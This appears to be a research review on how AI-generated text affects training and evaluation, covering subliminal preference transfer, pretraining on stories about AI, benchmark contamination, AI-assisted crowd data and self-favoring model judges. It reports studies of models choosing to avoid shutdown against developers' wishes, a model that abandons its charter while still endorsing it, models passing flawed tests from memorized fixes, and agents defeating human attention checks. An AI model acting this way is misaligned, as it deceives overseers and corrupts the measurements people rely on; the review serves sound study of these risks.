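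The usual explanation depends on the teacher and student starting with the same parameters. Training the teacher to prefer pandas changes its parameters slightly, which affects everything it writes, including numbers. A student with the same starting parameters can learn to imitate those numbers by changing in a similar direction, which also moves it towards preferring pandas. Cloud and colleagues found little transfer through numbers when the teacher and student had different base models.

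Later work shows that preferences can also pass between models that don't share a base, but much less often and much more weakly. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained many students with different settings. When teacher and student were the same small Pythia model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control student, and the median rise among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting parameters and had seen their training data in a different order, only 19% of students did, and their median rise was 0.8 points.

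Other pairs of models show a similar contrast. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen teacher that favored cats generated numbers for training other models. A Qwen student trained on them named cats in 57% to 80% of answers, but a Llama student did so in only a few percent. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo in either direction.

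The training method also matters. Most of these experiments used LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect peaked at a moderate number of added parameters and disappeared when they trained the whole model. The effect also depended on the prompt. At one setting, a Qwen student named wolves in 50% of its answers when it had the same standing instruction as in training and in 13% without it, compared with 9% for the untrained model. The paper's title overstates the result, because Tang and colleagues later found the effect in Pythia even when they trained all the parameters.

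A preference can survive several rounds of this training. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen teacher to like owls, then trained ten students in sequence, each on numbers generated by the model before it. Every student started as a fresh copy of the same base model. Across three such chains, the share of answers that mentioned owls fell from 100% for the teachers to 55.6% for the first students and 21.1% for the tenth. The unmodified model never mentioned owls in 300 answers. The researchers chose two of the three teachers because an unusually large share of their output passed the filter, so these rates may not be typical.

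When Vo and colleagues removed the standing instruction, the tenth-generation students stopped mentioning owls, but measurements of their internal activity still showed a shift in the teacher's direction. A behavioural test under the wrong conditions could therefore miss an inherited preference.

Subliminal learning has so far been shown only in the laboratory. The student models trained on thousands of examples from a single teacher, usually built on the same base model, whereas web text comes from many people and many models. The risk is greater for a company that trains a new model on a large amount of output from a closely related one. Web text may still pose a risk, because ordinary language seems to transmit preferences between model families better than numbers do. Tang and colleagues cite two studies that found this, but note that such text can also contain more meaning related to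 the preference.

### What models read about AI

Web text also contains a great deal about AI itself, from research papers to stories about murderous computers. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text affects how a model behaves when it acts as an AI assistant. They compared four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens.

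The first model trained on ordinary data, mostly from DCLM. For the second, a blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data as being about AI or hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000, and other documents replaced the flagged ones. The third and fourth models trained on the ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, including invented news stories, papers and film plots. One model's synthetic documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed them behaving well.

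The researchers then gave the models thousands of short scenarios, each with two possible actions. The misaligned action would serve an AI's interests against its developers' wishes, for example by avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to those in the first set of questions but not the second.

| Training data | Misaligned choices, covered questions | Misaligned choices, other questions |
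|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect, which extended to questions the examples didn't cover. The bad examples raised misaligned choices by only six percentage points, and only on the covered questions. The ordinary model chose the misaligned option 45% of the time, but random guessing would give 50%, so its rate may reflect weak preferences more than a tendency to misbehave.

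Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training on example conversations and preferred answers. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model whose earlier training included good examples still chose the misaligned action only 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model whose earlier training included bad examples now chose it less often than the ordinary model, although some other ways of adding the bad examples caused a lasting increase in misaligned choices. Adding the good examples also lowered average scores on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

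The comparison between the first two models is the only part of this experiment that tests text from the web, and it provides little evidence about slop. DCLM's pages date from before 2023, so people wrote nearly all of them. The added stories were AI text, but the researchers had them generated to make a particular point. Mass-produced articles could have a similar effect if they repeat familiar stories about dangerous machines, but the experiment didn't test this. It also used one training run per model and simple two-choice questions, and it didn't include the reinforcement learning on checkable tasks that large companies now use.

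Later training can easily override what a model learned from such documents. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues invented a shipping business whose AI dispatchers must assign crews according to a charter. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model of about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter's choice was also the cheapest. When the charter's choice and the cheapest one later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

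Changing 164 of the examples, or 2%, to favour the cheapest crew reduced the rate at which the model followed the charter to 13%. Baines and colleagues report that OpenAI found such effects tended to disappear when a model learned to reason at length, while Anthropic found that some lasted through reinforcement learning. In the shipping experiment, the model that had mostly stopped following the charter still described and endorsed it about as often as before, so asking it about its principles wouldn't have revealed the change.

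## How do test questions reach training data, and how far do scores mislead?

Benchmark questions get into training data because people publish, copy, translate and discuss them online, and because developers generate practice material that resembles them. This contamination can raise a model's score without making the model more capable. Researchers have measured score inflation of almost nothing to about 8% in released models. It can be much larger when researchers deliberately train a model on test questions. AI output probably makes leaks more common, but nobody has measured how many come from AI text on the open web.

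### How questions leak

The simplest leak is an exact copy. Researchers usually publish their benchmarks on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, and crawlers copy those pages. Copies can also enter during post-training. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of the open model Olmo 3. One of its post-training datasets contained at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles on which Olmo's developers had reported a score. The developers have since fixed the error.

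Test questions also reach training data in reworded form. One test question in MATH, a benchmark of competition problems that predates ChatGPT, is "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?" MATH's own training set includes "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?" Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found 79 such pairs in MATH in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*.

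With AI, this kind of rewording takes almost no effort. Anyone can have a chatbot solve every question in a benchmark and post the solutions, or write a hundred similar questions for a revision site. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that paraphrases, fragments of solutions and synthetic data can stay in a corpus after a developer removes the original questions, and can still point a model to the answers. This is plausible, but the paper does not measure it.

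The evidence about synthetic training sets is better. CodeAlpaca is a set of 20,000 programming exercises that an OpenAI model generated. Yang and colleagues searched it for problems from HumanEval, a coding benchmark, and found reworded versions of 21 of the 164. One asks for a function that adds the numbers from 1 to n. They found 31 in a sample of 500,000 items from The Stack, a collection of public code, so CodeAlpaca had about 17 times as many matches for its size. Part of the difference arises because CodeAlpaca consists of short exercises like HumanEval's, while most public code doesn't. A model that writes typical exercises will reproduce some test questions even if nobody intends it to.

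A model that can search the web may also find an answer during the test itself, however clean its training data.

### What a leak does to a score

Suppose 15% of a benchmark's questions have leaked, and a model gets 95% of those right and 60% of the rest. It reports a score of

0.15 × 95% + 0.85 × 60% = 65.25%

If the leaked questions are as hard as the others, the model would have scored 60% without the leak, so the inflation is 5.25 points. More generally,

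inflation = share leaked × (score on leaked questions − score on them without the leak)

The last term is hard to know. Spiesberger and colleagues found duplicates more often for the easier problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. If the model in the example would have got 80% of the leaked questions right anyway, the inflation is only 2.25 points. A simple comparison of leaked and unleaked questions can therefore overstate the harm. By the same formula, a widespread leak may barely affect the score of a very strong model, which has little left to gain.

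### Finding leaked questions

The usual way to find test questions in training data is to search for shared wording. GPT-3's developers treated a run of 13 matching words as contamination. Under that rule, a program searches the training data for every 13-word run in each test question and flags any match. GPT-4's developers used 50 matching characters instead.

A small change can defeat a check for shared 13-word runs. In a 25-word question, every 13-word run includes the 13th word, so replacing that word leaves nothing to match. Yang and colleagues reworded a question about duck eggs from GSM8K, a benchmark of primary-school maths problems, so that the ducks "produce" eggs instead of laying them and the owner "consumes" three instead of eating them. The longest run the two versions share is four words, although the arithmetic is identical.

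When the researchers trained Llama 2 13B on a reworded copy of the GSM8K test, its score on the original rose from 28.7% to 95.3%. Training on a Chinese translation of MMLU also raised scores on the original. These gains are worst cases, because the model saw a version of every question. However, a search for matching 10-word runs caught none of the reworded MMLU questions in the team's trials.

Yang and colleagues proposed a slower method, in which software finds the training texts closest in meaning to each test question and GPT-4 judges whether they match. It caught most paraphrases and translations in the same trials. Searching for approximate wording takes less computation. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) describes a tool that does this in trillion-word corpora and lists 36 test questions that exact search had marked as clean.

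Benchmark makers can also put the same long random string, often called a canary string, in every file. A developer can then drop any document that contains the string, and a tester can check whether a model can complete it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends strict filtering by such strings. But a student who posts a worked solution won't copy the string, so this method finds only copies of the original files that still include it.

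In 2023, Oren and colleagues proposed another test, for outsiders who can't see the training data. The order of questions in a benchmark file is usually arbitrary, so a model that wasn't trained on the file should be no more likely to produce the questions in that order than in any other. The tester compares the probability the model assigns to the whole file in its published order with the probabilities it assigns to 99 random orders. If the model wasn't trained on the file, the published order has only a 1 in 100 chance of ranking as the most probable. The test works only if the tester can see the model's probabilities and the training data contained the questions in their published order. It can't detect paraphrases scattered across the web.

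### Duplicates in meaning

A model can learn the answer to a test question from a training text that doesn't copy the question. Spiesberger and colleagues use the term soft contamination for training on examples that are equivalent to a test question in content but not in wording. For instance, one problem in MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, requires a function that flattens a nested list. Olmo 3's training data contain a function that does this by a different method.

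Researchers searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data for duplicates of test questions. Software picked out the texts closest in meaning to each question, and a language model checked up to 500 of them per question for duplicates. Every MBPP problem had at least one duplicate, as did 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. None of the standard filters the researchers tried, including those that OpenAI and Anthropic have described, removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates.

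These shares could be too low, because most of the pretraining data went unsearched. They could also be too high, because the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-duplicate pairs in a hand-checked sample. With 500 candidates per question, even a 1% error rate would produce about five false matches per question, though a second model rechecked the matches the first accepted. Many duplicates probably have no connection with the benchmark, since programmers have been writing code for tasks like flattening a list for decades.

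Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles in story form. Its score on the other half rose from 66% to between 86% and 88%, even though the fine-tuning data contained no duplicates of those questions. An auditor who removed only the leaked questions from the test would therefore still see an inflated score.

Results differed on other benchmarks. Training on reworded ZebraLogic puzzles didn't raise the score, and one set lowered it by more than eight points. Training on reworded MBPP problems raised the score on the unseen half by 7.2 points, but it also raised the score on HumanEval, another programming benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%. This suggests the model got better at programming in general rather than only at MBPP.

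The team then tested a more realistic amount of contamination. They trained three models on 10,000 ordinary examples, then repeated the training with 500 of those examples replaced by four rewordings each of 125 MuSR questions. After ten passes, the contaminated models scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher on the other 125 questions. However, the figure of four rewordings per question comes from MBPP, and the researchers found no duplicates of MuSR in Olmo's data. The experiment shows how much such a leak would raise MuSR scores, but it doesn't show that published scores are ten points too high.

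Exact copies of test questions seem to raise scores much less when a model is too weak to learn from them. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on web text plus 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test. Up to ten copies barely changed the share of problems solved, but around 100 copies made scores nearly perfect. For the largest model, with 344 million parameters, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training text, far more than an accidental leak would normally supply.

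These gains disappeared when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had only memorised the solutions. Further training on fresh text also weakened the effect. Results from models this small may not carry over to commercial ones, because larger models that already have some of the relevant skill can learn more general lessons from a leak, as they did with MuSR.

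Leaked test questions can also raise benchmark scores in place of a large amount of clean training data. In one test in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks. Another, trained on a slightly smaller set that included three copies of the benchmarks, averaged 53.3%. A model trained on 1.2 million clean examples averaged 61.2%.

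### Old questions against new ones

A direct way to measure inflation is to write new questions of the same difficulty and compare scores. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They had people write 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from any language model, and matched them to the old ones by number of steps and size of answer. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.1 of the old problems and 4.4 of the new ones, so the new set was no harder.

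The worst-affected models did 8% worse on the new problems. Models that assigned a higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to have larger drops, which suggests that some of them had partly memorised it. But the leading models of 2024 did about equally well on both sets, and even Phi-2, whose accuracy dropped by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems. Zhang and colleagues think that strong models learn to solve such problems in general, whether or not they have seen the test. Mistral Large is some evidence for this, because it was the only Mistral model with no sign of inflated scores, and its developer is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

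A more recent study, *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), compares older and newer questions for agents that search the web for obscure facts. With search turned off and four attempts per question, one model answered 44.5% of BrowseComp, an established benchmark. People then wrote 335 new questions that depend on facts from the previous 90 days. On these, every model scored below 2% without search. With search, scores were 25 to 40 points lower than on BrowseComp, although human searchers needed similar effort for both. The ranking of the models also changed.

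That gap is much larger than GSM1k's, but it measures something broader than contamination. A model can learn an old fact from ordinary training text without having seen the test question. The BrowseComp score is still misleading for someone choosing a search agent, because it mixes what the agent can find with what it learned in training.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks based on real bug reports from 12 public Python projects. The model edits the code, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI published this version in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, when the best score had reached 80.9%.

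One reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for 15 turns, varying its approach to draw out anything they had memorized. For some tasks, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem. In one case, Gemini recited both when given only the task's identification number.

GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter called "edit_only", which the task description didn't require. The model's written reasoning mentioned that this parameter had been added in about version 4.1 of Django, the software in question.

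The other reason was faulty tests. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model, o3, had often failed, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required a particular function name, and others checked for features the task description didn't mention. About 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the benchmark, were therefore flawed. A model that solved every other task would score 83.6%, and the best score was already close to that.

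Faulty tests lower scores and leaks raise them, but a leak can also help a model pass a faulty test. A model that has memorized the original fix can supply the unstated function name, so it can pass where an equally skilled model without the leak would fail. OpenAI didn't estimate how many points contamination had added. The leaked material was ordinary project history, including bug fixes written by people, so this case is strong evidence of contamination, but not by AI output.

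### Audits that found little effect

Some audits have found few leaks or little score inflation. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (Kim, Chung and colleagues, 2026) checked samples from four training corpora for 13-word matches with 12 benchmarks. For nine benchmarks, fewer than 0.3% of questions matched in any corpus. The highest figure was 11.25%, for BoolQ in FineWeb-Edu. BoolQ gives the model a passage and asks a yes-or-no question about it, so having the passage in the training data doesn't reveal the answer.

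Kim and colleagues were testing a way of choosing training text whose vocabulary resembles a benchmark's. Dropping the matched test questions changed the method's measured benefit by at most 0.05 points. In a stricter check, they removed the matching documents from one corpus and trained again, and the benefit fell from 4.13 points to 3.40. Both checks measured the advantage of one training set over another, so neither would detect a leak that raised both scores equally. They also say they can't rule out an effect on two of the benchmarks, SciQ and MMLU.

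*HRM-Text* (2026) describes a similar check on two small models. The researchers grouped test questions by how much of their text also appeared in the training data, then compared the groups' scores. They found a significant difference for only one model on one benchmark, and it disappeared when they required matches of 20 tokens instead of 13.

These results are good evidence that exact copies explain little of the scores. They don't rule out soft contamination, because both audits relied on matching words, which misses paraphrased questions. They are also compatible with the larger effects found elsewhere, because inflation depends on both the share of questions that leaked and how much the model gains from them. Few questions had leaked into Kim and colleagues' corpora, and the leading models in the GSM1k study had little to gain from leaked questions.

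### Tests taken with web search

An agent with web access can find test questions and their answers during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) ran Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch on six medical benchmarks and recorded every page it opened. For nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, which come from Indian medical entrance exams, the agent found a page with both the question and the answer. Its current answer was right 19% of the time in the step before it found such a page and 79% of the time in the step after.

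The effect on the final score was much smaller. Based on the published counts, the agent answered about 95% of the leaked MedMCQA questions correctly and about 85% of the others. Its overall score of 87.3% was therefore roughly 2.4 points higher than its score on the unleaked questions.

Wang and colleagues report that scores were inflated by up to 4% on 149 questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam. This seems to be the difference between the agent's overall score, 24.8%, and its score on questions for which the search results contained no suspicious web addresses, 20.8%. But the agent found the actual answer to only three of the 149 questions, so those answers can't have added more than two points. The questions with suspicious addresses may simply have been easier.

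Gemini Deep Research is the clearest example of a large leak with a small effect. For 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set of US medical licensing questions, it visited a page that gave the answer, but it scored 99% with search and 97% without. Limiting an agent to trusted sources doesn't reliably prevent leaks. Valyu, which seems to search curated collections such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on MedQA but a 78% leakage rate on a benchmark made from PubMed articles.

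Low-value AI pages could make such leaks more common by repeating test questions with worked answers. This is unconfirmed, because Wang and colleagues didn't check whether AI wrote the pages their agents found. Some experimental evidence does suggest that AI pages can crowd out others in search results. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) collected ten web pages for each of 1,000 search queries. They then had a small model, GPT-5-nano, combine these pages into new articles designed to rank well, and added the articles to the collection one at a time.

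| AI share of all pages | AI share of top ten results | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 68.2% |
| 33% | 42.9% | 69.5% |
| 50% | 68.1% | 69.1% |
| 67% | 81.0% | 67.7% |

The table shows results for a standard ranking method that matches words. When a language model did the ranking instead, AI pages also made up about 80% of the top results by the end. Accuracy hardly changed, partly because the AI articles were more often correct than the original pages (66.8% against 51.7%). A benchmark score would therefore not show that an agent had come to depend almost entirely on AI text.

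Deliberately misleading AI pages ranked less well. When they made up two-thirds of the pages, they took 19% of the top results under word matching and almost none when the language model did the ranking. The accuracy of the final answers fell by less than three points in both cases. The experiment probably overstates the problem for the live web, because every AI page was written to answer the exact query, with keywords taken from competing pages.

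Good pages also remained available throughout. *LiveBrowseComp* removed from a fixed collection every page that supported the right answer, and six models then averaged 6.2%, compared with 26.1% without search. The useless results led the models away from answers they could give without searching. Pollution that buries the good sources could therefore lower scores a great deal.

### What the remedies cost

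Keeping a test private prevents most leaks, but it is expensive, and outsiders can't inspect the questions. Zhang and colleagues started with 2,108 problems to get the 1,205 in GSM1k, and several groups of people reviewed them. To test commercial models, they still had to send the questions to the companies' servers and trust the companies not to train on them. They also held back some extra problems, which could help reveal a leak.

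Test questions can stay public if they are regularly replaced, because each set is useful only until models learn the facts in it. But people have to keep writing and checking new ones. For *LiveBrowseComp*, three people tried to solve each question, and the team discarded any that one of them solved within 30 minutes. At half an hour per attempt, this check alone comes to about 500 hours for the 335 questions that were kept. Other reviewers checked the evidence for every answer. Scores from different editions are also hard to compare, since a drop may only reflect harder questions.

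Wang and colleagues recommend testing search agents on a closed collection of documents that is the same for every agent and contains no test answers. This makes comparisons fairer, but the test no longer measures how well an agent copes with the live web, including its slop. For ordinary benchmarks, Spiesberger and colleagues suggest the easier precaution of reporting a second test of the same skill alongside the first. If only one score rises, the gain may be specific to that test.

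Tasks that a program can check, such as coding problems, don't need a human or AI grader, but they can still leak, and good checks are hard to write. After dropping SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken, mostly because of the same kinds of fault as before. By then, the best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a score of 80.3% means models are passing some of the broken ones, either because the tests are too lenient or because the models guess or remember what the tests require.

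OpenAI now favours new problems that experts write for testing. It cites GDPval, in which professionals write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the answers. This avoids both public leaks and automatic tests that fit the task badly, but writing each task and grading each answer takes an expert's time.

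## Are the human answers and ratings used to judge models still human?

People still give most of the answers themselves on Prolific, a well-studied website where researchers pay for survey answers and small tasks, but some of its competitors are much less reliable. Even a benchmark with no leaked questions usually depends on people to write reference answers, rate output or take the test for comparison. Many of them earn a fixed sum per task and can finish sooner by asking a chatbot.

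### How AI help distorts human data

A reference answer is an answer that a person writes for evaluators to compare with a model's. If the person used a chatbot, models get credit for resembling a chatbot. For example, if the chatbot gave the wrong weaning age for rabbits, a model that makes the same mistake scores higher than one that avoids it.

Chatbot ratings mixed in with human ones can reverse which answer wins. Suppose 40% of people prefer answer A to answer B, but chatbots choose A 80% of the time. If 30% of the ratings come from chatbots, A wins with 52% of the votes. A developer who used these ratings in post-training would be training the new model to favor the answer chatbots choose over the one most people prefer.

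Human baselines shift towards the AI's score. If unaided people score 60%, AI scores 90%, and 30% of the supposedly human answers come from AI, then

measured baseline = 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 90% = 69%

A model that scores 65% would appear worse than people when it is better. On a task that AI does badly, the error would instead make models look better than they should. If AI scored only 40%, for example, the measured human baseline would be 54%.

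Researchers could correct the baseline if they knew what share of the data came from AI. Assuming a 30% share would bring a baseline of 69% back to 60%, but assuming 10% would lower it only to 66.7%.

Evaluators also use surveys, for instance to find out what people want from a chatbot. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2026) write in *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* that AI answers vary less than human ones and over-represent the views of rich, educated Western societies. A survey that includes AI answers could therefore overstate how much people agree.

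The size and direction of the bias from AI-assisted answers depend on the study. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites a simulation in which AI help with 10% of answers reduced an experiment's effect from 0.40 to 0.36 standard deviations, as expected if the assisted answers showed no effect. In another simulation, AI help with 4.4% of answers inflated a result by 2.3 percentage points.

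### How many answers come from AI

In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* that 33% to 46% of the summaries they collected from workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) involved AI. They paid the workers a dollar each to summarise medical abstracts in about 100 words. They trained a detector on summaries people had written for the same task before ChatGPT and on summaries ChatGPT wrote. The detector flagged 21 of the 46 new summaries, or 15 with a stricter threshold.

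They also recorded keystrokes. All 15 summaries flagged under the stricter threshold contained pasted text, but so did 41 of the 46 summaries overall, so this is weak confirmation. Most of the flagged summaries shared little wording with the original abstracts, which is stronger evidence because it suggests that the workers had pasted in something else.

The team chose this task partly because it is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot, so the result probably shows how bad the problem can get rather than how bad it usually is. A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), moved the task to Prolific and tested several countermeasures with 720 people. According to Rilla and colleagues, up to 24% still used AI after the researchers asked them not to.

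Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, raised a different concern, that software could complete whole surveys without a person. He built an AI agent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless people and simple bots. Passing a check is therefore no longer good evidence that a person answered, although the experiment could not measure how often people use such agents. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that Westwood and others had overstated the danger. One of those who replied works for Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, and another used to advise it.

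In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) looked for AI agents among respondents on seven platforms. They first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and to several AI agents. They kept the five tests that people almost never failed and agents often did, then counted the respondents on each platform who failed at least one.

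| Source of respondents | Failed at least one test |
|---|---|
| In person | 2.4% |
| Prolific | 6.0% |
| Verasight | 8.6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% |
| Qualtrics | 19.6% |
| MTurk, through CloudResearch | 41.0% |

Each platform supplied between 76 and 205 respondents, and the difference between Prolific and the in-person group could be due to chance. MTurk stopped accepting new customers at the end of July 2026.

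People who look up answers or paste text can also fail a test for AI agents, so a failed test doesn't prove that an agent took the survey. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes research in which apparent bots turned out to be people in other countries who spoke little English and filled in surveys for money.

The flagged responses changed a result. When respondents rated how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys, the average was 2.33 on MTurk and 0.86 among people tested in person. After Zhang and colleagues removed the flagged responses, MTurk's average fell to 1.22, which was no longer significantly different from the in-person average. However, some of the flagged responses may have come from real people who use AI and see nothing wrong with it, in which case removing them would bias the survey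 in the other direction.

These tests may miss a person who asks a chatbot for help with a few answers. Sehgal and colleagues looked for such help directly in chat histories shared by 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly. They matched the chats with 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026, and used a language model to judge whether ChatGPT had contributed to an answer.

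ChatGPT had contributed to 1% of submissions, with no detectable rise over the period. Yet 68% of the workers had used it at least once. These workers averaged about 1,750 submissions each, and the 68% counts someone who used ChatGPT once the same as someone who used it every week. Just 21 workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

Much of the disagreement among published figures arises because some count people and others count submissions. The following two figures are shares of people. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a survey in which 34% of participants on a major platform said they had used AI for open-ended answers. In *Hybrid Panels* (2026), a pilot with about 300 people on Prolific, 73% reported no AI use and the rest reported only minor language edits.

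The 1% figure could be too low, because about three-quarters of the workers also used other AI services, whose records the researchers didn't have. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, since everyone in the sample was a regular ChatGPT user.

With 1% AI answers, the 60% baseline in the earlier example would rise only to 60.3%, but with 41% it would rise to 72.3%. The rate for a benchmark is probably above 1%, because hard test questions tend to take longer and pay better than a typical Prolific study, and Sehgal and colleagues found AI help more often in longer and better-paid tasks. Evaluators need to measure the rate for each test.

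### People who won't work without AI

Researchers can ask people to work without AI and still get a misleading result, because the people who agree are unusual. The evaluation group METR (2026) had this problem when it repeated its early 2025 study, which had found that experienced programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI tools.

The new study began in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of them from the first study. They listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. The returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI, and the new developers took 4% less. Both estimates were too imprecise to rule out no effect.

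METR doesn't trust these figures. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they wouldn't want to do without it. One developer avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI but 20 without. Another completed none of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI. METR had also cut its pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

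Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI halves the time for three of them but makes no difference to the rest. AI would save 15% of the total time. If the developer keeps those three tasks out of the study, the study will measure no saving. METR thinks its figures probably understate the benefit of AI for this reason.

The same selection can distort an unaided baseline. The baseline will be too low if the developers who refuse to work without AI are the best programmers, and too high if they are the ones who depend on it most. METR's data can't show which is more common.

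METR is considering running shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, or giving all developers the same fixed tasks. It could also assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would reduce the problem of withheld tasks but make recruitment even harder and the results less precise.

### What a human baseline should mean

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes testing a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school on the same tasks as the model, with the same instructions and the same access to outside tools. If those tools include a chatbot, the human baseline partly measures another model, although equal access is sensible for a calculator or a search engine.

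The right human baseline depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Suppose people score 60% on a test unaided and 85% with a chatbot, and a new model scores 75%. A psychologist comparing human and machine abilities would use the 60% baseline. An employer whose staff already use chatbots would use the 85% baseline, and might decide against replacing them with the model. The model is above one baseline and below the other, so "the human baseline" is ambiguous unless the evaluator says which tools people had.

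A baseline from people using AI also goes out of date whenever a better assistant appears, and it isn't independent of the assistant. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. 86% of the time, the analysts chose the option that the agent had been randomly assigned to favour. Because the assignment was random, the analysts' own preferences can't explain the high rate. If a benchmark's human answers came from sessions like these, a model could match them by favouring the same options as the agent.

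Most published benchmarks don't say which kind of human baseline they use, if they have one. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that handle images and found that only 49 gave a human baseline. Of those, one stated a time limit and another stated the screen resolution.

### Why model judges aren't a replacement

Evaluators could replace crowd workers with a language model, which works well for some rating tasks. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared how models and people label texts for research. Agreement between the models and the human coders closely followed agreement among the coders, while 165 crowd workers agreed with the coders less.

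But models also tend to rate AI text too highly. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models scored their own summaries higher than other summaries that people considered equally good. The three models they tested could tell their own text from other text more than half the time. When further training made a model better or worse at recognizing its own text, its preference for that text rose or fell accordingly.

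A model can prefer its own answer without bias if that answer is better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model could rightly choose its own output over a much weaker model's every time, and that early measures counted this as self-preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) avoids this problem by using tasks with one correct answer. On these tasks, a judge is biased if it picks its own wrong solution over a rival's correct one, but not if it picks its own correct solution.

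Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues compared 20 models and found that greater ability didn't reduce a model's preference for its own output when judging, and could make it stronger.

Some apparent self-preference may be a general preference for AI text. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that models share this general preference and detected no extra preference for their own output. Models favoring their own company's work doesn't seem to explain it either. In *The Quiet Bundling*, two coding agents graded 25 pieces of Python code with randomly assigned author labels. Neither gave meaningfully higher grades to code labelled as its own company's, and both slightly preferred code labelled as human. But the experiment tested reactions to a name, so it can't rule out a preference for a familiar style.

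A judge that favors all model-written text makes different ranking errors from one that favors only its own. Suppose a judge adds ten points to any text a model wrote. Two models that deserve 60 and 65 get 70 and 75, which keeps their order correct, but a person who deserves 70 now ranks below the second model. If the judge added the points only to its own text, it could also rank the two models in the wrong order.

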